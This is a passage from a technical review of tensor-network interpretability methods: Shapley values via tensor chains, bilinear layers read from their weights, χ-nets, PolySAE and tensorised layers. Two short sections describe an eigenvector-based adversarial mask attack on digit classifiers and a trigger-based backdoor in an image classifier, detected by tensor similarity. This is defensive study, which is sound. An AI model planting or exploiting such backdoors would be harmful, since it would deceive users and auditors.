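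The bond dimension a real model needs depends on how its interactions cross each cut. In *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions*, Katar (2026) arranged the interaction weights of all coalitions with features on both sides of a cut into a matrix. An exact chain needs a bond dimension of at least the rank of this matrix and at most two more.

Katar also measured six language models on 24 twelve-word sentences expressing positive or negative sentiment. Twelve words give 4,096 coalitions, few enough to run them all. Chains with moderate bonds approximated the results well, and the bonds were smaller when the words were in their normal order than when they were shuffled. Interactions of three or more words still accounted for 14 to 27 per cent of the variance, so a surrogate with only single words and pairs would have missed a substantial part of the models'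 behaviour.

The surrogate's shape can also match the data. In *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026), the surrogate for a molecule has one core per atom and joins two cores if their atoms are chemically bonded. On molecules with at most 20 atoms from the Mutagenicity dataset, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's values and the exact ones was 0.993 for atoms and 0.969 for pairs. For triples, adding training coalitions that differed only in a few neighbouring atoms raised the similarity from 0.48 to 0.91. Heidari and Rabusseau warn that higher-order interactions can be inaccurate even when $R^2$ on unseen coalitions is high.

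Explaining a molecule once with TN-SHAP-G, including the fitting, took 198 seconds on average, compared with 12 seconds for GraphSHAP-IQ, an exact method for graph neural networks. For most molecules, TN-SHAP-G was faster only when the same molecule had to be explained about 50 times, or more than five times with a faster setup. Since the Shapley values of a given prediction don't change, a user could save them instead of recomputing them.

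### What it means for a feature to be absent

The example treated an absent feature as 0, but a patient always has an age and a blood pressure. The TN-SHAP paper begins with two definitions of $v(S)$. In the interventional version, $v(S)$ is the average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others vary as they do in the whole dataset. In the observational version, the others vary as they do among cases that match the values in $S$.

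The selector instead replaces $\psi(x_r)$ with zero at $t = 0$. Heidari and colleagues standardised each input to a mean of zero and described learned curves with $\psi(0) = 0$, so an absent feature takes its average value. This is a baseline definition, with one fixed substitute for each feature.

The choice matters even for the running example. Suppose each feature equals 1 with probability 1/2, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are always equal, and $x_1$ is independent of them.

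| Substitute for absent features | Shapley value of $x_1$ at $(1,1,1)$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | 3 |
| Their means, ½ | 2.125 |
| Values from the whole dataset (interventional) | 2.25 |
| Values from matching cases (observational) | 2.58 |

The bias channel gives the same result as the interventional definition if the features are independent and every curve $\psi$ averages to zero over the data. In the table, the first condition fails because $x_2$ and $x_3$ are dependent. The second can fail for any learned curve. For example, $\psi(x) = x^2$ is zero at the mean of a standardised feature, but its average over the data is 1. Replacing the zero with the average of $\psi$ would fix this, but correcting for dependence requires information about how the features depend on each other.

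A difference in definitions may also explain an odd result in the Diabetes test. Ten features have only 1,024 coalitions, so 10,000 queries are enough to cover them all. Yet with that many, KernelSHAP-IQ and a second sampling method both reached a cosine similarity of only 0.6787 for pairs. Since they agreed to four decimal places, they probably both computed the correct values under a different definition of absence. If so, the table of results understates the accuracy of sampling, and TN-SHAP's apparent tie with it on pairs is little evidence that the two are equally accurate.

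In the later paper, Heidari and Rabusseau state the baseline explicitly and treat it as the user's choice. This is more satisfactory because the network then represents exactly the coalitions the user has defined.

### Exact values from the model and the data

Marzouk and colleagues keep the interventional average and calculate it exactly. They assume the model is already a tensor network and represent the data distribution as a second one. Each feature gets a small tensor that works as a switch. If the feature is in the coalition, the switch passes the model the feature's value from the input being explained. Otherwise, it passes a value from the data distribution. Another network holds the Shapley weights. Contracting all these tensors together gives the Shapley values of all features for any input.

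Computing Shapley values for networks of arbitrary shape is #P-hard, because such a network can encode a logical formula, and one could then use its Shapley values to count the assignments that satisfy the formula. The problem is tractable when the model and the data distribution are both chains. The weights depend only on how many features are present, and a chain can keep a running count, so the weights also form a chain. For each feature, one can therefore merge the model's core, the data's core, the switch and the core for the weights into a single core. This gives one chain, which takes polynomial time to contract.

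A chain also suits parallel computers. Once the input is fixed, each core is a matrix, and it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair is multiplied first. Different processors can therefore multiply the first and second matrices, the third and fourth, and so on at the same time. Each round halves the number of matrices, so a chain of 64 takes six rounds. Marzouk and colleagues proved that, with polynomially many processors, the total time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the input size.

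The number of processors could still be very large. The bond dimension of the merged chain is the product of its parts' bond dimensions, and the chain for the weights alone has bonds of up to $n^2$. With 64 features and bond dimensions of 10 for both the model and the data, the merged bonds could reach 409,600, although many matrix entries would be zero.

The result also applies to linear models, decision trees, tree ensembles and linear recurrent networks, because they can all be rewritten as chains. In a decision tree, each path to a leaf is a product of yes/no conditions, so the whole tree is a sum of products. This is a CP form, and therefore also a chain. A tree ensemble adds up such sums, so it has the same form. A linear recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers by a linear rule, much as a chain passes numbers along its bonds.

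Polynomial-time methods for trees already existed. Marzouk and colleagues add the fast parallel calculation and allow the data to follow any distribution in chain form, including Markov models and Born machines. The calculation can therefore account for dependence between features, which TN-SHAP's bias channel ignores.

Some common models are already sums of products, so they need neither a surrogate nor a conversion. Mohammadi and colleagues study several of them, including a standard model of survival times. For one of these models, with 396,065 features, they calculated all the Shapley values in about five minutes per explanation on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of up to $10^{-6}$ per feature reduced this to 0.36 seconds.

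### Why the width of a neural network matters

Ordinary neural networks do not reduce to small chains in this way, and computing Shapley values is hard even for a single neuron with a sigmoid output. Marzouk and colleagues studied binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all $+1$ or $-1$. They found that the problem stays hard with only one hidden layer, because such a network can encode a difficult logical formula. If the width is fixed, however, the computation time grows only polynomially with the depth and the number of inputs.

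The reason is how much information a chain's bonds must carry. Each neuron in a binarised network switches on if at least $r$ of its inputs have the right sign. For each neuron, a chain that reads the inputs one by one must count, up to $r$, how many have had the right sign. A layer with $w$ neurons needs $w$ counts at once, which gives on the order of $r^w$ combinations. With $r = 10$, five neurons have 100,000 combinations and fifty have $10^{50}$. Another layer adds one more stage of contraction but doesn't multiply the number of combinations in this way.

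Fixing the width is a severe restriction in practice. The neural network in the Diabetes test had 256 neurons in its widest layers. It was not binarised, but a binarised network of that width would allow about $10^{77}$ combinations even with $r = 2$. Approximating a network with a surrogate is therefore still more realistic, although the surrogate's accuracy is in doubt.

### What Shapley scores leave out

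Even exact Shapley values can give a misleading picture of a function. The additive function $g = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ has the same output as $f$ at $(1,1,1)$ and the same Shapley values, 3, 2 and 1. Setting $x_1$ to 0 reduces $g$ from 6 to 3 but reduces $f$ to 0, and no one could predict this difference from the Shapley values alone.

Adding interactions distinguishes the two functions, but interactions have several definitions. The table compares three of these definitions for $f$, with absent features set to zero. The last two divide the output among single features and pairs only.

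| Features | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 3 | – | – |

The score for $x_2$ alone can be positive, zero or negative depending on the index, although adding $x_2$ never lowers the output. Each column is correct under its own definition. The Shapley interaction index averages over the presence of other features, so its scores overlap and do not add up to 6. Shapley–Taylor keeps the original weights for single features and divides the triple's weight among the pairs. Faith-Shap fits the best approximation that uses only single features and pairs, and its negative scores offset pair scores that are too large.

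Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, prefer Faith-Shap for this guarantee of a best fit. They also use a tensor train, but it represents the formula that turns coalition outputs into scores, so the method works with any model. This made the calculation up to 280 times faster than their baseline. The calculation still requires the model's output for every coalition, so their experiments stopped at 20 features.

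A more fundamental objection is that such scores may reveal little about other cases. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations of single predictions are useful for every input only if the function is already simple. They imagine a user who knows the model's function class and its prediction for one case. An explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other cases that the user could not already rule out.

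Under this definition, interventional Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The values for one case depend only on the tree's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that case. A deep enough tree can produce any predictions for a finite sample of other cases and still have the same Shapley values. A tree of limited depth has too few leaves to do this, so its values are informative.

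The result even holds for additive models built from trees of unlimited depth, for which Shapley values recover each feature's contribution exactly. If age adds two points to the risk of a patient aged 50, it could still subtract five at 51, because the curve need not be smooth. Dependent features cause another problem. Günther and colleagues give an example in which two features are always equal, so changing the function on impossible combinations can produce any desired scores without changing any real prediction.

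A multilinear function with the fixed map $[x, 1]$ passes their test. It has finitely many weights, $2^n$, so a large enough sample determines them, and Shapley values then exclude some patterns of predictions. But this is a weak test, because for 64 features the Shapley values provide only 64 equations for $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ unknown weights. Learned curves of unlimited complexity would bring back the problem of the additive models.

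Günther and colleagues suggest supplementing explanations with evidence that the function is simple or stable. A surrogate with a small bond dimension and a low error on unseen inputs could provide some such evidence, and Heidari and colleagues propose studying the connection. However, the evidence depends on which inputs the test covers. The coalitions for one patient contain only that patient's values and the substitutes for absent features, so a good fit on them does not restrict what the model predicts for anyone else.

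## Reading bilinear neural network layers from their weights

TN-SHAP fits a surrogate because an ordinary neural network does not reduce to a small tensor network. The alternative is to train a network whose layers are small tensors. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) did this by removing one function from a layer that many language models use. They could then work out from the weights, without running the network on any data, which input patterns raise or lower a chosen output.

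### A layer made of products

A standard layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies an activation function to each hidden value, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The activation function is often ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. ReLU zeroes different hidden values for different inputs, so no fixed table of interaction weights describes the layer for every input.

Gated layers, which are now common in language models, compute two sets of hidden values, $Wx$ and $Vx$. They apply the activation function to one set and multiply the two sets entry by entry. A bilinear layer does the same without the activation function. With a final matrix $P$, its output is

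$$y = P\,[(Wx)\odot(Vx)],$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$y_k = \sum_{i,j} B_{kij}\,x_ix_j, \qquad B_{kij} = \sum_h P_{kh}W_{hi}V_{hj}.$$

The table $B$ has one index for the output and two for the input, so the layer is exactly a third-order tensor in CP form, with one term per hidden unit. For a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, the three matrices hold 3.1 million numbers, while $B$ has 134 million entries.

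Every term in a bilinear layer's output multiplies two inputs or squares one, as in SPAM's second-order part. Adding a constant 1 to the input also allows linear terms, which capture the effect of each input on its own. Pearce and colleagues left the constant out of most of their models because the models performed just as well without it.

### From one output to a few squares

To explain one output, such as a classifier's score for the digit 5, we combine the slices of $B$ that contribute to it. If $u_k$ is the weight of $y_k$ in that output, the combined slice is the interaction matrix $Q_{ij} = \sum_k u_kB_{kij}$, and the output is $\sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}x_ix_j$. Because $x_ix_j$ equals $x_jx_i$, we can replace $Q_{ij}$ and $Q_{ji}$ by their average. This makes $Q$ symmetric, and a symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The output is then a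 weighted sum of squares:

$$x^\top Qx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2.$$

Take a layer with two inputs, one hidden unit and the output $(x_1+2x_2)(2x_1+x_2)$. Its interaction matrix, before and after averaging, is

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\4&2\end{bmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{bmatrix}2&2.5\\2.5&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 4.5 and $-0.5$, with eigenvectors along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so the output equals

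$$2.25\,(x_1+x_2)^2 - 0.25\,(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

The first square alone approximates the output well for many inputs. At $(1,1)$ it gives the exact answer, 9, and at $(1,0)$ it gives 2.25 instead of 2. At $(1,-1)$ it gives 0 instead of $-1$, so how accurate it is depends on which inputs occur.

Each square is large if the input resembles the eigenvector or its negative. An input that matches positive and negative parts equally well gives zero.

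### Patterns in image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers for MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing. Each classifier had an embedding matrix, one bilinear layer and an output matrix. The researchers calculated the eigenvectors for each class and used the embedding matrix to turn them into images.

Many of these images are easy to describe. The first two positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 pick out its top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two its lower part. Some negative eigenvectors respond to strokes that would turn the digit into a different one. For clothing, the leading eigenvectors mostly pick out edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

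A few eigenvectors account for nearly all of the accuracy. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), used a layer of width 300, which gives 300 eigenvectors per digit. Keeping only the ten with the largest eigenvalues per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent. That leaves 100 images for the whole classifier, which a person can look through in a few minutes. The leading eigenvectors were also similar in models trained from different random starting values, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. The degree-by-degree parts of Convy and Whaley's classifiers were far less consistent.

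The images are clear only if training is regularised. Without regularisation, the eigenvectors had large values at the edges of the image, where pixels are almost always black. Adding random noise to the inputs of every layer removed most of these large values and raised accuracy from 98.05 to 98.34 per cent. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the images cleaner still but returned accuracy to its original level. In the later paper, weight decay reduced the number of eigenvalues that mattered. Measurements in its appendix show that input noise increased this number, although Pearce and colleagues state the opposite in the main text.

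Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a task with a known answer, taken from a public challenge to work out how a network labelled MNIST images. The rule was to answer "true" if an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. They trained a bilinear model on the same task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector looked like the target 1. The method succeeded, but the task suited it unusually well, since a single squared term already responds to both a pattern and its negative. The method also couldn't analyse the original network, which was not bilinear.

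Better evidence comes from an attack on the digit classifiers. Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to construct faint masks that make the model see a chosen digit when added to an image. They did this without any training and without running the model. The masks reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled. For a model trained without noise, the attack worked with a mask confined to the rarely used edge pixels. The eigenvectors therefore revealed a weakness that ordinary test images would probably not expose.

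Some eigenvectors still combine several meanings. For example, one for the digit 1 has positive and negative parts that match 1s with different slants, and it responds to both because its dot product with the input is squared.

### Naming the inputs of a language model

An eigenvector of an image classifier can be drawn as an image, but the inputs to a layer inside a language model are activations, long lists of unlabelled numbers, so a second method is needed to interpret them. Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and approximate each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it by reading the passages in which it is most active. If $f_a$ and $f_b$ are the directions of two input features, the weight of their product in the chosen output is $2f_a^\top Qf_b$.

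They applied this method to a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One output feature activates on words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. Its largest interactions pair a negation feature with a feature that makes negative words more likely. Neither has much effect alone, so the layer reverses the sentiment only when both are present.

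The interaction matrix for this feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and $-0.66$. A product of two perpendicular directions always produces one positive and one negative eigenvalue because, like the drug interaction in SPAM, it splits into a difference of two squares. Each eigenvector therefore mixes negation with sentiment, and the description "negation times negative sentiment" comes from the labelled features. Values computed from the two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activity, or 0.76 when the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example by hand.

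They then looked at many output features in this model and in two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. A correlation of 0.75 corresponds to about 56 per cent of the variance, so much of the computation remains unexplained even for features with relatively high correlations.

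The result also depends on how long the autoencoder is trained. In one test on the largest model, training it 16 times longer raised the average correlation achieved with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Someone who judged the autoencoder by its error alone could wrongly conclude that the layer's interactions were too complicated to read.

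### When the true patterns are not perpendicular

The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen perpendicular, but the patterns that a network has learned may not be. Suppose an output is $x_1^2 + (x_1+x_2)^2$, so that its two patterns are $x_1$ and $x_1+x_2$. The eigendecomposition turns it into

$$2.62\,(0.85x_1+0.53x_2)^2 + 0.38\,(0.53x_1-0.85x_2)^2,$$

rounded to two decimal places. Both formulas describe the same function, but neither eigenvector matches a pattern in the first one.

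As with polynomial networks, a second output that combined the same patterns in different proportions could show which formula is right, but calculating eigenvectors for one output at a time leaves this information out. Pearce and colleagues expect the requirement that eigenvectors be perpendicular to matter most when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest decomposing the whole tensor into sparse patterns that need not be perpendicular.

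Gauge freedom causes a related problem, because whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the coordinates. In the example with eigenvalues 4.5 and $-0.5$, suppose an embedding matrix doubles $x_1$ and the bilinear layer then halves it. The function is unchanged, but the leading pattern becomes roughly $x_1+0.88x_2$ instead of $x_1+x_2$. The similarity between separately trained digit classifiers suggests that this freedom did little harm in those models.

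### Deeper networks

When one bilinear layer follows another, the second multiplies quantities that are already products of two inputs. The polynomial degree therefore doubles with each layer, reaching $2^L$ after $L$ layers. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) calls such a network a χ-net. Appending a constant 1 to the input lets the network also represent lower-degree terms.

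A χ-net is also a tree-shaped tensor network. Each layer uses its input twice, and if we draw a separate copy for each use, three layers unfold into a tree with eight copies of the image at the bottom. The output is linear in each copy, though not in each pixel, since a pixel can multiply itself. The tree has seven cores, but only three are distinct because cores in the same layer are identical.

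This repetition doesn't make the layers easy to read one at a time. In the two-layer digit models of Pearce and colleagues, each eigenvector of the second layer has its own set of eigenvectors in the first. A width of 300 gives up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit, and each further layer would multiply that limit by 300.

Dooms and colleagues analyse the whole tree instead. They first put it in a canonical form, as one does for a chain. For each bond, they then calculate which directions contribute most to the complete tensor and discard the rest. They tested this on a three-layer network with bonds of size 256, trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table compares the effective bond sizes with those found by decomposing each core separately.

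| Bond | Each core separately | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

Most directions that look important within one core hardly affect the network's output. Removing about 70 per cent of all bond dimensions left accuracy unchanged, and removing about 90 per cent reduced it only slightly.

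The remaining network was mostly linear in its first two layers. About 90 per cent of the norm of their interaction matrices came from products with the constant 1, which pass a pattern on. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the leading eigenvector for each digit in the last layer back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear. The resulting images look like the digits 0 to 9.

This network is a weak test of whether people can read deep interactions, although the images are appealing. The next table lists accuracy by network depth.

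| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

A purely linear model reaches only 23 per cent, so products of two inputs matter a lot. But going from one layer to three adds just 1.6 points, and the trained network apparently makes little use of the products of up to eight inputs that three layers allow. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models with complex interactions across layers to be harder to interpret. Their method also needs memory proportional to the cube of the width, so one layer of width 4,096 would require storing about 69 billion numbers.

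### Comparing two networks

Two deep bilinear networks can be compared exactly, even if no one can read them. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) calculate the cosine similarity of the networks' complete tensors layer by layer, without writing the tensors out. The measure ignores differences in weights that leave the function unchanged, such as swapping $W$ and $V$. It equals 1 only if the networks compute the same function up to a positive factor.

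They tried it on a one-layer SVHN classifier with a backdoor. In the last phase of training, 10 per cent of the images carried a small black diamond and the label 9. The model then labelled 96 per cent of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81 per cent. The table shows how well several measures separated versions of the model saved before and after the backdoor was introduced. Each number is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

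| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected a change that is barely visible in the model's results on clean images, and calculating it separately for each digit traced the change to the 9. However, an auditor would need a version of the model from before the attack, and the score does not describe the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also compared versions of a two-layer language model during training and found distinct phases that were less clear in other measures. They acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting changes than at identifying the components responsible.

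### The cost of removing the activation function

These methods require bilinear layers, which most deployed models do not have. Whether developers would switch depends partly on how much performance they would lose. Pearce and colleagues trained language models of about 30 million parameters with bilinear, ReGLU and SwiGLU layers, which are all gated. ReGLU uses ReLU as its activation function, and SwiGLU uses a smoother curve common in current models. The table gives the final loss, where lower is better.

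| Training budget | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6 per cent less data to match the bilinear model, but the bilinear layers ran faster, so the difference almost disappeared when training time was equal.

Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, found a similarly small drop in performance in models with about 500 million parameters, where bilinear and SwiGLU layers did about equally well. The models of Pearce and colleagues still used ordinary attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words, which is not a tensor network. Riggs replaced most of the attention with a tensor version too, and the model then needed about 4 per cent more training data to reach the same loss. It also had about 10 per cent more parameters,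 and the software for ordinary attention was better optimised. Allowing for such differences, Riggs estimates that the new attention is between 15 per cent worse and 10 per cent better. In smaller models the tensor versions did much worse, which Riggs attributes to settings tuned for ordinary attention.

Existing models can be converted to use bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually removed the activation function from its gated layers while training it on 120 million tokens (words or pieces of words). After another 280 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of an unconverted copy with the same extra training, and the gap was still shrinking. A difference of 0.05 makes perplexity, the exponential of the loss, about 5 per cent higher. But the converted model has different weights and computes a different function,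 so an explanation of it may not apply to the original.

### Feature interactions in ordinary language models

Researchers can also leave the language model unchanged and put the products into the tool that analyses it. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, which covers seven stages from splitting text into tokens to interpretability, reports only a handful of very recent works that analyse multilinear structure to understand a model.

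One of these works adds interactions to a sparse autoencoder. An ordinary one rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features, so "star" and "coffee" contribute the same directions whether a text is about Starbucks or about drinking coffee under the stars. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add directions for pairs and triples:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i a_i z_i + \sum_{i,j} b_{ij}z_iz_j + \sum_{i,j,k} c_{ijk}z_iz_jz_k.$$

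Here $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, and $a_i$, $b_{ij}$ and $c_{ijk}$ are directions in activation space. With 16,384 features there are 134 million pairs, so PolySAE builds the directions for pairs and triples from a few dozen numbers per feature, much as a factorisation machine does. For GPT-2 small, this adds only about 3 per cent to the autoencoder's parameter count.

Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on four language models with up to 2 billion parameters by predicting properties of a text, such as its language or sentiment, from a single feature. PolySAE raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by about 8 points on average, with nearly the same reconstruction error. The gain was about 12 points for GPT-2 small but only 3 for Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. These results support the claim that modelling interactions produces better features,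 but the test did not check the interactions because it used only individual features.

Their evidence on the interactions is weaker. The strength of a pair's interaction had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features occurred together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of features in an ordinary autoencoder. Koromilas and colleagues take this as a sign that PolySAE captures how meanings combine. But random interaction strengths would also have a correlation near zero, and covariance naturally rises when features occur together.

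GPT-4o-mini, another language model, rated how well each of 70,000 interactions matched a concept that combined its two features. It scored 8,550 of them (12 per cent) above 0.9 out of 1. These include "coffee" with "star", which leads to Starbucks. An interaction picked at random, though, is unlikely to have a clear meaning.

Koromilas and colleagues also used pairs of features to steer GPT-2. For example, adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model complete a sentence about a disputed pipeline with "Keystone XL". PolySAE's directions worked better than those of an ordinary autoencoder for 21 of 27 concepts. However, the researchers added only the two first-order directions, $a_i + a_j$, without the learned interaction $b_{ij}$, so the experiment does not test whether $b_{ij}$ has the right meaning.

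*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) uses products in the autoencoder to study a language model with ordinary layers, the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. Each autoencoder feature is a weighted sum of squares of the activations, so it has an interaction matrix with eigenvectors. Projecting activations onto a feature's three leading eigenvectors gives a plot that a person can inspect. One feature responds to particular years, and another takes opposite signs for "in" before a time and "in" before a place.

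In one version, each feature can combine only a few squares from a shared dictionary, whose directions need not be perpendicular. Five dimensions were enough to describe most of its features well. Without that restriction, reconstruction was better but most features used nearly all dimensions, so a quadratic form alone did not make the features simple.

Training also did not produce one consistent set of features. In autoencoders that differed only in how strongly they favoured sparse activity, individual features agreed by 15 to 50 per cent, while the overall spaces they covered agreed by more than 90 per cent when the settings were similar. An interpretation of a single feature therefore partly describes one training run. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether removing a feature changes Qwen's behaviour as its plot suggests. Both kinds of autoencoder describe the activations at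 one point in a model, but they do not make the layers that produce those activations easier to read.

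## A tensorised layer compared with an ordinary one

Developers can also keep a network's activation functions and store only its weight matrices as tensor networks. This is called tensorising a layer, and its usual purpose is to save memory. Hamreras, Singh and Orús (2025) argue in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* that tensorising could also help people understand a network, because the bonds between the cores carry intermediate values that an ordinary layer does not have. Their paper, revised in 2026, includes a controlled test of whether those values are easier to interpret than ordinary neurons.

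### Factorising a weight matrix

Take a layer with four inputs and four outputs, and split both into two blocks of two. Its weight matrix then consists of four smaller blocks:

$$W = \left[\begin{array}{cc|cc}1&1&2&2\\0&1&0&2\\\hline 0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&1\end{array}\right],\qquad A=\begin{bmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Every block of $W$ is a multiple of $B$, and the entries of $A$ are the multipliers. The two cores $A$ and $B$ therefore store the whole layer in eight numbers instead of sixteen. An ordinary low-rank factorisation would save nothing, because $W$ has full rank.

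Most matrices need a sum of several such products,

$$W = \sum_{\alpha=1}^{\chi} A^{(\alpha)} \otimes B^{(\alpha)},$$

where $\otimes$ means replacing each entry of the first matrix by that entry times the second matrix. The index $\alpha$ is the bond, and the number of terms $\chi$ is the bond dimension. Splitting the blocks further gives a chain with more cores.

A tensorised layer can need far less storage than an ordinary one. In *Tensorization of neural networks for improved privacy and interpretability*, Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García (2025) give the example of a matrix from the language model BERT with about 2.36 million weights. A chain with bond dimension 10 would replace these with 3,850 numbers, although such small bonds might make the approximation poor. Using the chain would also take about 2.81 million operations, compared with 2.36 million for the original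 matrix. The layer has to restore its full list of outputs each time because the activation function acts on every neuron separately.

The cores of a tensorised layer relate blocks of neurons, whereas each core of an exponential machine belongs to a named feature, such as a word in a review. In the example, $A$ describes how the blocks combine and $B$ how the positions within a block combine. Hidden neurons have no natural order, so the blocks are arbitrary. If we swap the second and third inputs, along with the weights that feed them, the network computes the same function. But the four blocks of $W$ are then no longer multiples of one matrix, and the required bond dimension rises from one to four, the maximum for a layer of this size. Wang and colleagues also find that the order of the indices and the shapes of the blocks can greatly change how much accuracy a network loses at a given level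 of compression.

### The layer as a stack

We can apply the two cores one after the other. Applying $A$ first combines the blocks and gives four intermediate values:

$$h = (x_1+2x_3,\;\; x_2+2x_4,\;\; x_3,\;\; x_4).$$

Applying $B$ within each block then gives the outputs $h_1+h_2$, $h_2$, $h_3+h_4$ and $h_4$, the same as multiplying by $W$. Each step is a linear layer in which most weights are zero, so a tensorised layer is equivalent to a stack of sparse linear layers with no activation function between them. The values passed between these layers are the bond features. With a larger bond dimension, there is one set of bond features for each value of $\alpha$.

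Applying $B$ first gives the same outputs, but the intermediate values are then $x_1+x_2$, $x_2$, $x_3+x_4$ and $x_4$. The sum $x_1+2x_3$ appears only when $B$ is applied second.

### Testing the bond features

Hamreras and colleagues trained MNIST digit classifiers in which one layer, with 128 inputs and 16 outputs, consisted of two cores with a bond dimension of 32. They compared these with ordinary dense networks of equal width, using five random seeds. Class purity measured how strongly each feature's activity concentrated on one digit, with 1 as the best possible score.

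The two kinds of network were equally accurate, but purity was 0.832 for the bond features and 0.926 for the dense control's features. At the main threshold for counting a feature as active, none of the 32 bond features in the reported model responded to only one digit. That count depends heavily on the threshold, so it makes the bond features look worse than they are. When Hamreras and colleagues varied the threshold, the curves for the two networks were almost the same. The bonds did not separate the digits better than ordinary neurons by either measure, and they did worse on purity.

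The layer in this test was not compressed. A bond dimension of 32 is the maximum for these shapes, so the cores can represent any 128-by-16 matrix. They hold 3,072 numbers, compared with 2,048 in the matrix, and would hold fewer than the matrix only at a bond dimension of 21 or lower. The test therefore examines readability without any loss of accuracy from compression. It does not show whether smaller bonds would produce cleaner features by forcing the layer into a simpler structure.

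The scoring may have put the bond features at a disadvantage. Suppose the 128 inputs form eight blocks of 16 and the outputs four blocks of four, which fits the sizes above. The first core then produces 64 intermediate values for each of the 32 values of the bond index. Hamreras and colleagues averaged over the other indices before scoring, which leaves a single number per bond value. In the four-input example, averaging the intermediate values gives

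$$\tfrac14(x_1+x_2+3x_3+3x_4),$$

which no longer distinguishes $x_1$ from $x_2$. If the averages in the MNIST test were plain ones, each bond feature was likewise a weighted sum of just eight numbers, the average activity of each input block. An ordinary neuron can give all 128 inputs different weights, so it has a much better chance of picking out one digit.

Gauge freedom is a more basic problem. Suppose one bond value responds only to 3s and another only to 8s. A change of gauge can replace them with their sum and difference, which both respond to both digits. The purity of 0.832 therefore describes only the cores that training produced, and other cores for the same layer would have other scores. An ordinary neuron followed by an activation function has much less of this freedom, because mixing two neurons before the activation usually changes the result.

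### Would extra views explain more?

Hamreras and colleagues reply that the benefit of tensorising is having more places to look inside a layer and equivalent views of the same layer, not cleaner features. This could help, since a useful combination of neurons might be visible in one view and hidden in another. But anyone can also create extra views of an ordinary layer, for example by applying a singular value decomposition to its weight matrix after training. Having more places to look also raises the chance of finding a pattern by luck. In the blocks described above, the first core produces 2,048 intermediate values per image, and a few of them could look meaningful even if the cores were random.

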